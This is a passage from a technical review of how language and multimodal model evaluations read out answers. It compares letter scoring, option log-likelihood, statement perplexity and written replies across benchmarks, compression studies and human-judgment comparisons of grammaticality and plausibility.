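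Lan and colleagues also measured the margin between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". Removing the object shrank the margin, but it usually stayed positive, so the answer usually didn't change. An evaluator who records only whether answers are right or wrong would miss this effect.

When they offered "unknown" as a third option and covered the pictures in heavy noise, Qwen3-VL 32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78%. LLaVA-1.5 7B never chose it. A readout that compares only "yes" and "no" records one of those two answers even when a model would have chosen "unknown".

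### Weak and strong models

How well a model handles lettered questions seems to determine which readout gives it the higher score. Most of the models from 2023 handled letters badly and did better when evaluators scored the option texts. The small models that Zeng and colleagues tested on POPE also did worse with letters than with a plain "yes" or "no". The models in BloomBench handle letters well, and scoring the option texts greatly lowered their results.

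Stronger models are therefore not generally less sensitive to the readout. Qwen2.5-VL 3B stayed between 85% and 87% on POPE with all four next-token readouts, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost more than 20 points on BloomBench when the evaluators switched to scoring the option texts by log-likelihood. Gemma 3 27B, one of the best models with written letters, lost 55 points in the same switch. Agreement among next-token readouts does not guarantee that a log-likelihood readout will agree with them.

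Even the evidence that stronger models are stable across next-token readouts is weak. Qwen was the largest of the four models, but it also came from a different family and had different training, so its stability may not come from its size. It also wasn't fully stable on ChartQA, where spelling variants alone raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 76.9%, a difference of seven questions.

Zeng and colleagues tested no model larger than three billion parameters. Abootorabi and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion but didn't compare different next-token readouts. The three studies didn't score any model on the same questions with all four of bare answers, letters, option texts and free writing, so we don't know whether the bare readout's results would be closer to those from letters or those from option texts for a model like Gemma 3 27B. The studies also don't show how much the readout matters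 for today's largest models, many of which reason at length before they answer.

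## Text-only experiments on model size, instruction tuning and compression

Researchers have compared readouts on many more text-only models than multimodal ones. *ReForm-Eval* tested 16 multimodal models, whereas *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 text-only models on ten datasets with 88,910 questions in total. Larger models did much better than smaller ones when the prompt listed the options and the model answered with a letter, but only slightly better when the evaluators turned each option into a separate statement and compared the statements' likelihoods.

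In a control experiment on 51 models, when the prompt listed the options, accuracy rose with model size about as steeply under likelihood scoring as with written answers. This suggests that larger size can improve accuracy under both methods, and that listing the options mattered more than the choice of method.

### What may not carry over to images

Text-only tests usually compare several texts in the same context, so the language prior and text length can affect the likelihood scores. These effects cancel out in tasks like DevBench's vocabulary test, which compares one word across several pictures. The text-only results are therefore most relevant to benchmarks that offer several answers for one picture.

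A picture also provides evidence that a bare statement lacks. A photo of a corgi would make "corgi" a more likely continuation of "The animal in the photo is a" than "poodle", which nothing in the text alone does. Likelihoods may therefore separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly in multimodal models. But a model that misperceives a picture will tend to be wrong with every readout, which would shrink the differences between them.

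Skill with answer formats probably carries over better, because a multimodal model produces its answers through a language model. BLIP-2's success with option letters also suggests that it does. But further training on pictures can change such skills, so results for a language model may not hold for a multimodal model built on it.

### Written letters and separate statements

Bondielli and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models with about 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They left out models that reason at length before answering. The questions cover subjects such as school science, common sense and health, and have 5.35 answer options on average.

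For the generate-and-parse readout, the evaluators gave each model the question and options and asked for only the letter of the correct option. They used greedy decoding and searched the reply for an option's letter or text. They counted a reply with more than one answer as an error.

For the log-likelihood readout, another language model rewrote each question and option as a statement. For example, "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by the option. The evaluators gave the tested model each statement without the question or the other options, and chose the statement with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of minus the length-averaged score, so the statement with the lowest perplexity also has the highest length-averaged score. This method is therefore the averaged log-likelihood readout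 applied to a whole sentence.

Accuracy with statements rose slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range, and changed little with instruction tuning. Accuracy with written letters rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Small models often did much worse with letters than with statements, while the largest did much better with letters.

Bondielli and colleagues call the size at which written letters overtake statements the break-even point. Tuned models reached it at substantially smaller sizes than base models, although accuracy rose at a similar rate in both groups. A simple calculation shows how a fixed gain can move this point a long way. Suppose that accuracy with letters is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n* for a model of size *n*, and that accuracy with statements is a constant *s*. The break-even size is then:

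$$n^*=10^{(s-a)/b}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a tenfold increase in size adds 20 points and tuning adds 10 points at every size. Tuning then divides the break-even size by 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2. Part of the observed shift in break-even size may come from the prompts, because tuned models received a direct question in their chat format, while base models received a sentence to complete.

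The break-even point also depends on the questions. Models had to be larger to reach it on SciQ, a set of science questions, than on OpenBookQA. Accuracy with statements was already between 65% and 85% on SciQ, so written answers had to be more accurate to match it.

### Why accuracy with statements may stay flat

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its likelihood preferences into answers, without greatly changing those preferences. The results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit if likelihood scoring measures knowledge poorly. If wording often determines which statement gets the lowest perplexity, accuracy could stay flat while models learn more. For most models, the average difference in perplexity between the two best statements was close to zero, so small wording effects could easily change the choice.

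Length can also affect the ranking in a way that doesn't arise when an evaluator scores only the option. In this invented example, two statements share an opening of ten tokens with a total log probability of −30:

| Option | Tokens | Log probability of option | Average for option | Average for whole statement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −31.5 / 11 = −2.86 | 17.5 |
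| Long | 3 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −35.1 / 13 = −2.70 | 14.9 |

The short option has the higher total and average log probability. The long option still has the lower perplexity, because its three tokens are all easier to predict than the average token in the opening. This could happen regularly, since the first words of a statement with no context are often hard to predict.

Bondielli and colleagues used language models to check the statements. Two models classified 99% of a sample of 900 as keeping the original meaning, and one classified the statements for a question as sharing a sentence pattern 95% of the time. They also found that the statements were about as long as the questions and answers they came from. These checks don't show that the competing options were equally long.

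### Likelihood scoring with the options in the prompt

In the control experiment, the prompt contained the question and all the options, and the evaluators scored each option as a continuation. Accuracy rose with model size at a rate that didn't differ significantly from the rate for written answers (*p* = 0.58).

| Readout | Form of the question | Options in the prompt | Who produces the answer | Accuracy as models grow |
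|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written letter | Question | Yes | The model writes it | Rises steeply |
| Likelihood of each option | Question | Yes | The evaluator compares scores | Rises steeply |
| Perplexity of each statement | Statement | No | The evaluator compares scores | Rises slowly |

A high *p*-value doesn't prove that the two rates are equal. The two readouts' accuracies also had a correlation of only 0.54, so one can't replace the other when judging a particular model. But the experiment shows that likelihood scoring can improve steeply with model size.

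The comparison leaves out a common readout, in which the prompt contains the question but no options and the evaluator scores each option's text. BloomBench used this method with pictures. The statement readout removes both the options and the question, so the control can't show how much each contributes. Listing the options could help by letting the model compare them and use clues in their wording, and by putting the exact wording in its context, which reduces surface-form competition.

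### Scoring labels or texts under the same prompt

If listing the options in the prompt matters most, changing only the scored text should have a smaller effect. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using 18 open models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. They listed the options in every prompt, scored either the full text of each option or just its label, such as "(B)", and picked the option with the highest summed log probability.

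Label scoring and text scoring with unlabelled options ranked the models almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.98, and a model's rank differed by about half a place on average. This partly reflects the wide range of model sizes, from 360 million to 32 billion parameters. Two methods can easily both rank the largest model above the smallest and still order models of similar ability differently.

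The scoring method had a clearer effect on which questions the models got right. Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical map that places questions close together when the same models tend to do well on them. They then checked how often neighbouring questions had the same correct label or position. If *O* is the observed share of matching neighbours and *N* is the share expected by chance, their measure is:

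$$A=\frac{O-N}{1-N}$$

With the same labelled prompt, label scoring raised this measure by 0.063 over text scoring for 17 of the models (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095), and by 0.091 with the smallest model included. If a quarter of neighbours match by chance, an increase of 0.063 means about five more matching neighbours in every hundred. Success therefore depended more on which label was correct under label scoring than under text scoring.

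When Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels without moving the options, models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label 19% of the time, which suggests that most models weren't simply sticking to a favourite letter. Because the options stayed in place, the 57% could include a preference for a position as well as for an answer. In the remaining 24% of cases, both the option and the label changed.

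A strong lean towards one answer can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Luo and colleagues also analysed leaderboard results for 1,348 models. On a logic task, BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their accuracies of 49% and 51% make both models look as if they were guessing, although they disagreed on every question.

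Correcting such biases statistically differs from changing the readout. When Luo and colleagues estimated each label's effect and removed it from the 17 models' scores, the rank correlation with text scoring fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

### Why small models do worse when asked

Earlier experiments help explain why small models fall behind when they have to answer a question directly. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from child psychology. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that has nothing to do with the ability being tested, such as understanding the instructions. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding readout for each ability:

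| Ability | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Compare the likelihoods of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Show both sentences, ask which is more correct and compare "1" with "2" |
| Predicting a word | Measure the probability of a passage's last word | Ask which word comes next, then measure its probability |
| Completing number patterns | Compare the likelihoods of given answers | Let the model write the answer |
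| Trick questions | Compare the likelihoods of the right and the tempting answer | Let the model write the answer |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

For three of the four abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the readouts in log odds:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{a_{\text{less}}}{1-a_{\text{less}}}-\log\frac{a_{\text{more}}}{1-a_{\text{more}}}$$

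Here *a* is the accuracy with either the less or the more demanding readout. Accuracies of 70% and 50% give a gap of 0.85, and accuracies of 95% and 90% give 0.75. On this scale, the gap is therefore less likely to shrink just because large models are close to 100%. For word prediction, the comparison uses log probabilities instead.

The gap generally shrank as models grew. The link with size was statistically significant for every ability except trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The weakest of these significant links was for grammar (*p* = 0.046). The gap showed no clear change with size in the Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training. Both abilities appeared earlier in training with the less demanding readouts.

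Task demands can explain why written answers catch up with likelihood scores as models grow, but not why written answers do much better than likelihood ranking of statements in the results of Bondielli and colleagues. If likelihood scoring were simply a purer measure of the same knowledge, the gap should shrink towards zero without reversing. Either ranking statements must add its own difficulties, or listing the options must give large models extra help. Grammar tests avoid much of this problem because the two sentences differ by a word and their relative probability is close to what the test is meant to measure.

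### Lettered options and tuning

Some of the clearest evidence that training affects the use of listed options dates from 2022. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared GPT-3 with two models that OpenAI had made by training it further. InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, and Codex had learned from computer code. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, in per cent, was:

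| Model | Separate options, sum | Separate options, average | Separate options, prior-corrected | Letters, with all options listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 41.8 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |

When options were scored separately, InstructGPT's best score was only one point above GPT-3's, but when the models answered with letters, its score was 36 points higher. Bondielli and colleagues found the same pattern across many newer models. The 2022 comparison, however, included the question in the prompts for separate options, so the contrast doesn't depend on rewriting questions as statements.

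Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model ties letters to options, which they and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) call symbol binding. To measure it, Robinson and colleagues put the options in every possible order and recorded how often a model picked its most frequently chosen option. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a model that always outputs "A" picks each option in six of them, so it scores 25%. On 100 questions, GPT-3 scored about half as high as Codex and the larger InstructGPT model. The smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%, so instruction tuning wasn't enough by itself.

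They then tested Codex on 20 datasets. Letters beat separate scoring by an average of 8.3 points without worked examples, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with several. These averages probably understate the advantage, because for each dataset they compared letters with whichever of the three separate-scoring formulas did best on the test questions. With several examples, separate scoring did better on four datasets, three of which mostly had very short answers.

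Another experiment showed that separate scoring is sensitive to how the options are written. Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the options on three datasets. Codex's accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points when it scored each option separately, but by only 1.3 points when it answered with a letter, because the changes made the option text harder to predict and left the letters themselves unchanged.

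### When the first token contradicts the written answer

A model that can use letters doesn't necessarily begin its reply with one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the highest first-token score to the answer that six instruction-tuned models went on to write. A follow-up by an overlapping team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Gemma 7B. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some of the results in per cent were:

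| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

For Mistral, the two readouts gave different answers to one question in ten but almost the same accuracy.

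The researchers used greedy decoding, so most mismatches must come from replies that don't start with a letter. For example, Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and other replies began with "Sure".

In the follow-up, the researchers tried to fix this by reading a later token, the third for Gemma and the second for Llama 2, whose replies started with a space. This made the token-based answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. Written answers from Gemma and Llama 2 also changed less than the token-based ones when the options were reordered. For Mistral, whose token-based and written answers mostly agreed, both were equally sensitive to option order.

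Refusals cause a different kind of mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but a first-token readout still gives it a letter for each one. On survey questions about public issues, its first-token answers disagreed with its written responses up to 66.2% of the time, and refusals accounted for many of those cases. When the model refuses, the letter scores might still show which answer it favours, but a user would receive only the refusal.

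An example answer in the prompt can also affect first-token and written answers differently. When the prompt used "Answer: C" to illustrate the format, Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Scoring written answers can also introduce error, because the choice has to be extracted from the reply. The two papers report the same first-token accuracy for Llama 2 7B on MMLU (34.9%) but different accuracies from written answers (41.0% and 43.1%), possibly because the choices were extracted differently.

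### Scoring the wrong position

First-token scoring can still fail badly with newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, used four methods to test Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Prompt and readout | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples, written letter | 77.2 |
| Chat format, five examples, written letter | 75.2 |
| Plain text, five examples, likelihood of each choice | 75.8 |
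| Chat format, letter scores at the first position | 21.1 |

The first three results are within two points of each other, so likelihood scoring worked well with a suitable prompt. The last result is 56 points below the best and about what guessing would give. Verma attributes the low score to a mismatch between the chat format and the position the scorer read. Qwen3 can write its reasoning before answering, so the first position may have been part of that reasoning, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

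The difference between written letters and likelihood scoring in the chat format was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. An evaluator who checked the method on Mistral would have had little reason to expect it to fail on Qwen. Subtracting the same correction from every model's score wouldn't help, since the error differs so much between models.

Measured accuracy can also be unreliable when the model writes out its answer. Verma used three rules to extract answers from the same set of Qwen3-8B replies to mathematics problems, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule. In another test, accuracy was 93.2% when replies were limited to 1,024 tokens but 0.08% when they were limited to eight, because the shorter limit cut off every reply.

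### Compression and the choice of readout

Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which saves memory. This is called quantization. To find out what it costs, they test the same model before and after. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, point out that the measured change has two parts:

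$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=\Delta_{\text{true}}+\Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

The second part is the change in the readout's error. For example, if compression strengthens a model's preference for the first option, its accuracy when answering with letters can change even when its knowledge doesn't.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters. One of the tests was HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, 4-bit compression changed accuracy by the following amounts on the same 2,000 questions:

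| Scoring rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Separate options, average | +9.8 |
| Separate options, sum | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

Depending on the rule, an evaluator could report that compression helped the model, made no difference or did serious harm.

Option-order preference explains part of this. HaluEval's original order always puts the correct answer first. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in that order when answering by letter and 0.5% when the options were swapped, so it chose the first option almost every time. When each option was scored separately, it got 47.6%, no better than guessing. Compression to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three.

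Balancing the order of the options, however, didn't make the readouts agree. Abbas and colleagues compared 64 changes in accuracy, from eight models, two levels of compression and four sets of questions. The rank correlation between changes measured by scoring letters and changes measured by scoring each option separately was 0.10. It was still 0.13 when they put each option in every position and combined the results.

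Random error can't account for such low correlations. The researchers repeatedly split the questions in half and checked how well the changes in one half matched those in the other. This gave reliabilities of 0.70 for separate scoring and 0.84 for letters. Two measures of exactly the same thing with those reliabilities should have a correlation of about:

$$\sqrt{0.70\times0.84}\approx0.77$$

The sum and the average, which both score options separately, had a correlation of 0.60, close to their ceiling of 0.62. So listing the options made more difference overall than the choice of formula. But the choice of formula could still affect whether a particular result was significant. Of the ten significant changes that Abbas and colleagues found with the average, only one was also significant in the same direction with both the sum and the prior-corrected score.

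The study recommends separate scoring with more than one formula for small models, but this advice may not suit larger ones. On ARC-Easy, four of the eight models, including both Qwen models, already scored higher with letters, while three of the other four fell to chance. The study tested no models above two billion parameters, so it can't show whether the disagreement about compression shrinks as models grow.

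With 8-bit compression, a model's answers also depended on which other questions were in the same batch. Across six models, rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the choices. In two of the models, it changed more choices than compression had. Comparisons of two readouts on a model compressed this way therefore need to use the same batches, or some of the paired transitions will come from the batching.

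## Human judgments as the standard: which readout looks more human

No readout consistently matches human judgments best. With small and older language models, comparing the probabilities of two sentences usually matches people's judgments better than asking the model about the sentences. With some larger and newer models, asking for a written judgment works just as well or better. The result also depends on the task people were given, such as rating one sentence or choosing between two, and on how researchers measure agreement.

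### Measuring a sentence's probability or asking about it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what text-only models have learned about language. The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word after an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet". The other method puts the opening in a question about which word is most likely to come next, then compares the same two probabilities after the question. Hu and Levy call an answer to such a question a metalinguistic judgment.

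| Task | Material | Direct method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | 384 factual sentences and 222 news openings | Probability of the true last word | Ask for the next word, then measure the same probability |
| Judge plausibility | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "the interview" | Compare the two last words | Name both words and ask which is more likely |
| Judge one sentence's grammar | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has studied" or "have studied" | Compare the two sentences | Ask whether each is a good sentence and compare "Yes" with "No" |
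| Compare two sentences' grammar | The same 735 pairs | Compare the two sentences | Show both, ask which is better and compare "1" with "2" |

The experiments used three wordings of each question and tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The direct method nearly always did best. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words better when it received an instruction. The two methods agreed less when the question was further from next-word prediction. Models that beat chance on the grammar questions did better when they saw both sentences together.

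The experiment also read the answers to the questions from probabilities, mostly with a next-token readout, so it didn't compare probabilities with written text. It shows that a model can assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one and still favour the wrong answer when asked about them. The results were scored against correct answers rather than people's choices, so they concern accuracy more than human-likeness.

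Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer such a question doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this with the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to language models. A tired person may recover from a mistake with more time, but extra time doesn't change a model's probabilities, so Katzir concluded that its mistakes must reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that sentence probabilities could count as competence and answers to prompts as performance. Examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's errors without changing its weights.

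Hu and Levy's conclusion about failures is sound, because one well-controlled success shows that a model has the relevant information. But it doesn't follow that sentence probabilities measure everything a model knows. They also gave no examples in their prompts and tested no chat models, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for those.

### Plausible and implausible events

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether instruction tuning changes this picture. They took base and tuned versions of three models with seven billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) and compared the summed log-likelihoods of plausible and implausible sentences. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. Accuracy in per cent was:

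| Type of implausible sentence | Example | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | "The laptop bought the teacher" | 100 | 93–97 | 93–94 |
| Unlikely object | "The actor won the battle" | 99 | 91–93 | 91–93 |
| Unlikely roles | "The boy tutored the nanny" | 95 | 71–82 | 71–74 |

The last type is the best controlled because both sentences in a pair contain the same words and both nouns refer to people. A model therefore cannot find the answer from rare words or from a general association between people and actions. The models fell furthest behind people on this type.

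Kauf and colleagues then asked about plausibility in four ways, using instructions close to those that people had received. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts, but Mistral did not. On the pairs with unlikely roles, its tuned version scored 84% when it chose between sentences "1" and "2", and 73% by log-likelihood. The base version scored 63% with the choice prompt and 82% by log-likelihood. Tuning would therefore seem to have made Mistral worse at judging plausibility if an evaluator used only log-likelihoods, but much better if they used only the choice prompt.

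Small changes to the question also affected scores. The tuned Mistral scored 61% when it rated each sentence from 1 to 7, but 46% when it had to say "Yes" to the plausible sentence and "No" to the implausible one. Guessing would score 25% on the Yes/No version. Kauf and colleagues call log-likelihood the more reliable measure because it worked reasonably well for every model, although it wasn't always the most accurate.

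Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, in *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, gave people and models exactly the same instructions. One group of people saw two contexts, such as "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", and chose the one that made more sense with "Aalok and Ben are friends". Another group rated each combination from 1 to 5. For the log-likelihood readout, the researchers scored the same final sentence after each context, so its prior probability cancelled. Accuracy in per cent was:

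| Model | Choice | Rating | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 53 | 50 | 72 |
| MPT 7B | 49 | 50 | 79 |
| MPT 7B chat | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| MPT 30B | 49 | 51 | 82 |
| MPT 30B chat | 51 | 64 | 83 |

The choice prompt may have failed because of the order of its options. In the published counts, MPT 7B picked the context labelled C1 in 346 of 350 trials. If that context always came first in the prompt, the model was favouring the first option, and its answers are almost no evidence of whether it associates liking with friendship.

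People's choices and ratings led to the same preferred context 96% of the time. For MPT 7B, agreement was 83%, but this is no evidence of consistent judgment. Its ratings also favoured C1, in 290 of the 350 comparisons, and two unrelated sets of answers with such strong leans would agree about 82% of the time. This problem applies generally to using agreement between readouts as a sign of human-like stability, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable.

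### Which words to count

How well a log-likelihood readout matches human judgments can depend on which part of the text the evaluator scores. In their second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." This sentence makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween", but not after a remark that Anna was a cute child.

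The six models gave "beak" a higher probability after the costume than after the unhelpful context in 90% to 99% of items. When the researchers scored the whole sentence, the figure was only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a model can easily predict the yellow tail, even though the sentence makes no sense in the unhelpful context. In some cases, the later words were more probable after the unhelpful context, which partly cancelled the effect of the surprising word.

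The log probability of the critical word closely followed people's average judgments of whether these sentences made sense. The tuned models' answers to a question showed a broadly similar pattern but fit the judgments less well. Adding up the log probabilities of every token is therefore a poor default when people's judgments depend on one surprising word.

### Choosing a method that flatters the model

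Questions about irony, metaphor and indirect requests give a less consistent result. Tsvilodub and colleagues used seven kinds of such questions, with human answers from an earlier experiment, and compared five methods on four models:

- The model writes an answer, and the researchers classify it by hand.
- The researchers score the text of each option.
- The researchers list all the options and score their labels.
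- The model rates each option on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the points, weighted by their probabilities.
- The researchers compare numerical representations of the question and each option.

No method was best for every model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only model that did better writing freely than with labels, had the highest accuracy and the closest match to human judgments of any combination of model and method. For OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the best method also depended on the kind of question, with free writing, option texts and labels each doing best on some kinds.

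Their measure of fit is the log-likelihood of the human answers if people chose the intended interpretation as often as the model did. For question type *c*, let *k*<sub>c</sub> be the number of human answers that match the intended interpretation, out of *n*<sub>c</sub>, and let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the model's rate. Apart from a constant, the fit is:

$$\log L=\sum_c\left[k_c\log p_c+(n_c-k_c)\log(1-p_c)\right]$$

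This formula uses only one rate for each type of question. If people and a model both interpret 80% of ironic remarks correctly, the fit is as good as possible for irony, even if they misunderstand completely different remarks. Accuracy and fit were fairly strongly correlated in these results. An evaluator therefore can't use the measure to determine whether a readout reproduces people's particular mistakes. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend that later work compare the whole distribution over the options.

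Tsvilodub and colleagues had 14 ways to score the same questions, counting the different formulas and rating scales. If 14 equally good methods differed only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one would look, on average, about five points better than it really was. The inflation would be smaller in practice because methods applied to the same questions share some of their errors, but a researcher could also exploit real differences between the methods. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that the freedom to choose among methods can lead to overstated results even when nobody intends to mislead, and they suggest choosing the analysis in advance.

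Their own rating results illustrate the problem, since they report whichever of four scales worked best for each model. The rating method still did worse than the leading methods despite this advantage, which strengthens their advice against using it.

### The dispute over grammaticality

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether they may judge people by their answers and models by their probabilities. The disagreement began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half were ungrammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing C for correct or N for not correct.

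Davinci2 was right 59% of the time, davinci3 56% and ChatGPT 57%. The models answered "yes" to about three-quarters of all questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also changed between repetitions. Dentella and colleagues argue that a speaker who has learned a rule should apply it consistently, and that models should be even more consistent because they don't get tired or distracted.

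The changing answers are weaker evidence than the low accuracy. The researchers used the models' default settings, under which the models presumably chose words partly at random. If a model's probability of "yes" for a sentence stays at *p*, two successive answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. That is close to the rate of changes the researchers estimated. Greedy decoding would remove nearly all of these changes without changing what the model had learned.

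Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each sentence, they wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test (a minimal pair) and compared the log-likelihoods of the two. The models did perfectly or almost perfectly on every construction except centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another. People were right on only 47.1% of the centre-embedding sentences.

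The models' preferences also followed people's judgments. The higher a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability) was relative to its partner's, the fewer people accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes this as evidence that the strength of a model's preference reflects degrees of grammaticality. Some of the correlation must come from the divide between correct and incorrect sentences, since people usually accept the correct ones and models usually assign them higher probability. Correlations within each group would show whether the models also track finer differences.

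Hu and colleagues add that the original labels don't always match people's judgments. The test labels "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. A model that classifies the sentence as grammatical loses accuracy for giving the same answer as those participants.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that this applies different standards to people and models. People had to give a verdict on a single sentence, whereas the models had their probabilities for two sentences compared and didn't have to give a verdict. A speaker of English can reject "Apple ate I an" without seeing a correct version beside it.

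The critics' best argument is about single sentences. If a low probability indicated poor grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They found that even the best cut-off for Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as asking the models directly.

However, a model with perfect sensitivity to grammar could produce the same result. Long sentences and sentences with rare words have low probabilities whether or not they are grammatical. Suppose that the log-likelihoods of grammatical sentences have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that every violation lowers a sentence's log-likelihood by exactly δ. Comparing minimal pairs then gives 100% accuracy. The best accuracy with a single cut-off, when half of the sentences are ungrammatical, is:

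$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10 and δ is 5, the result is Φ(0.25), or 60%. A cut-off can therefore fail even when the models are sensitive to grammar. Its failure still shows that a sentence's raw probability is a bad substitute for a person's judgment of it, which supports the critics on this narrower point.

Minimal pairs are a fair test of whether a model has learned to favour grammatical sentences, because they hold other influences on probability roughly constant. They aren't enough to show that a model judges sentences as people do, because it is the researcher who compares the model's probabilities for the two sentences. Testing that claim requires giving people and models the same task.

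Hu and colleagues also ran such a test, giving four models the exact instruction to answer C or N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original labels. For the newer models, this counters the charge of a double standard, although the sentences were public by then and could have been in their training data. It is also awkward to call these models "human-like", because a model that is more accurate than people on these labels must sometimes give different answers from theirs.

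Some of the critics have continued to use written answers. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, December 2025) tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Among other errors, the model accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. This error isn't clearly inhuman, given how badly people did on centre embedding in the earlier experiment.

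### Rating sentences after seeing a picture

In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) extended this comparison to models that take images. They collected 75 English sentences and made 225 flawed versions by translating them into Czech, French or German and back with an old translation system. People rated how natural each sentence was, from 1 to 4, after seeing a relevant picture, an irrelevant one, or none.

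The researchers asked seven models for the same ratings. For the five open models, they also calculated the length-averaged log-likelihood of each sentence. The table gives rank correlations, first with no picture and then with a relevant picture.

| Model | People and written ratings | People and log-likelihood | Written ratings and log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B | 0.66, 0.26 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.30 |
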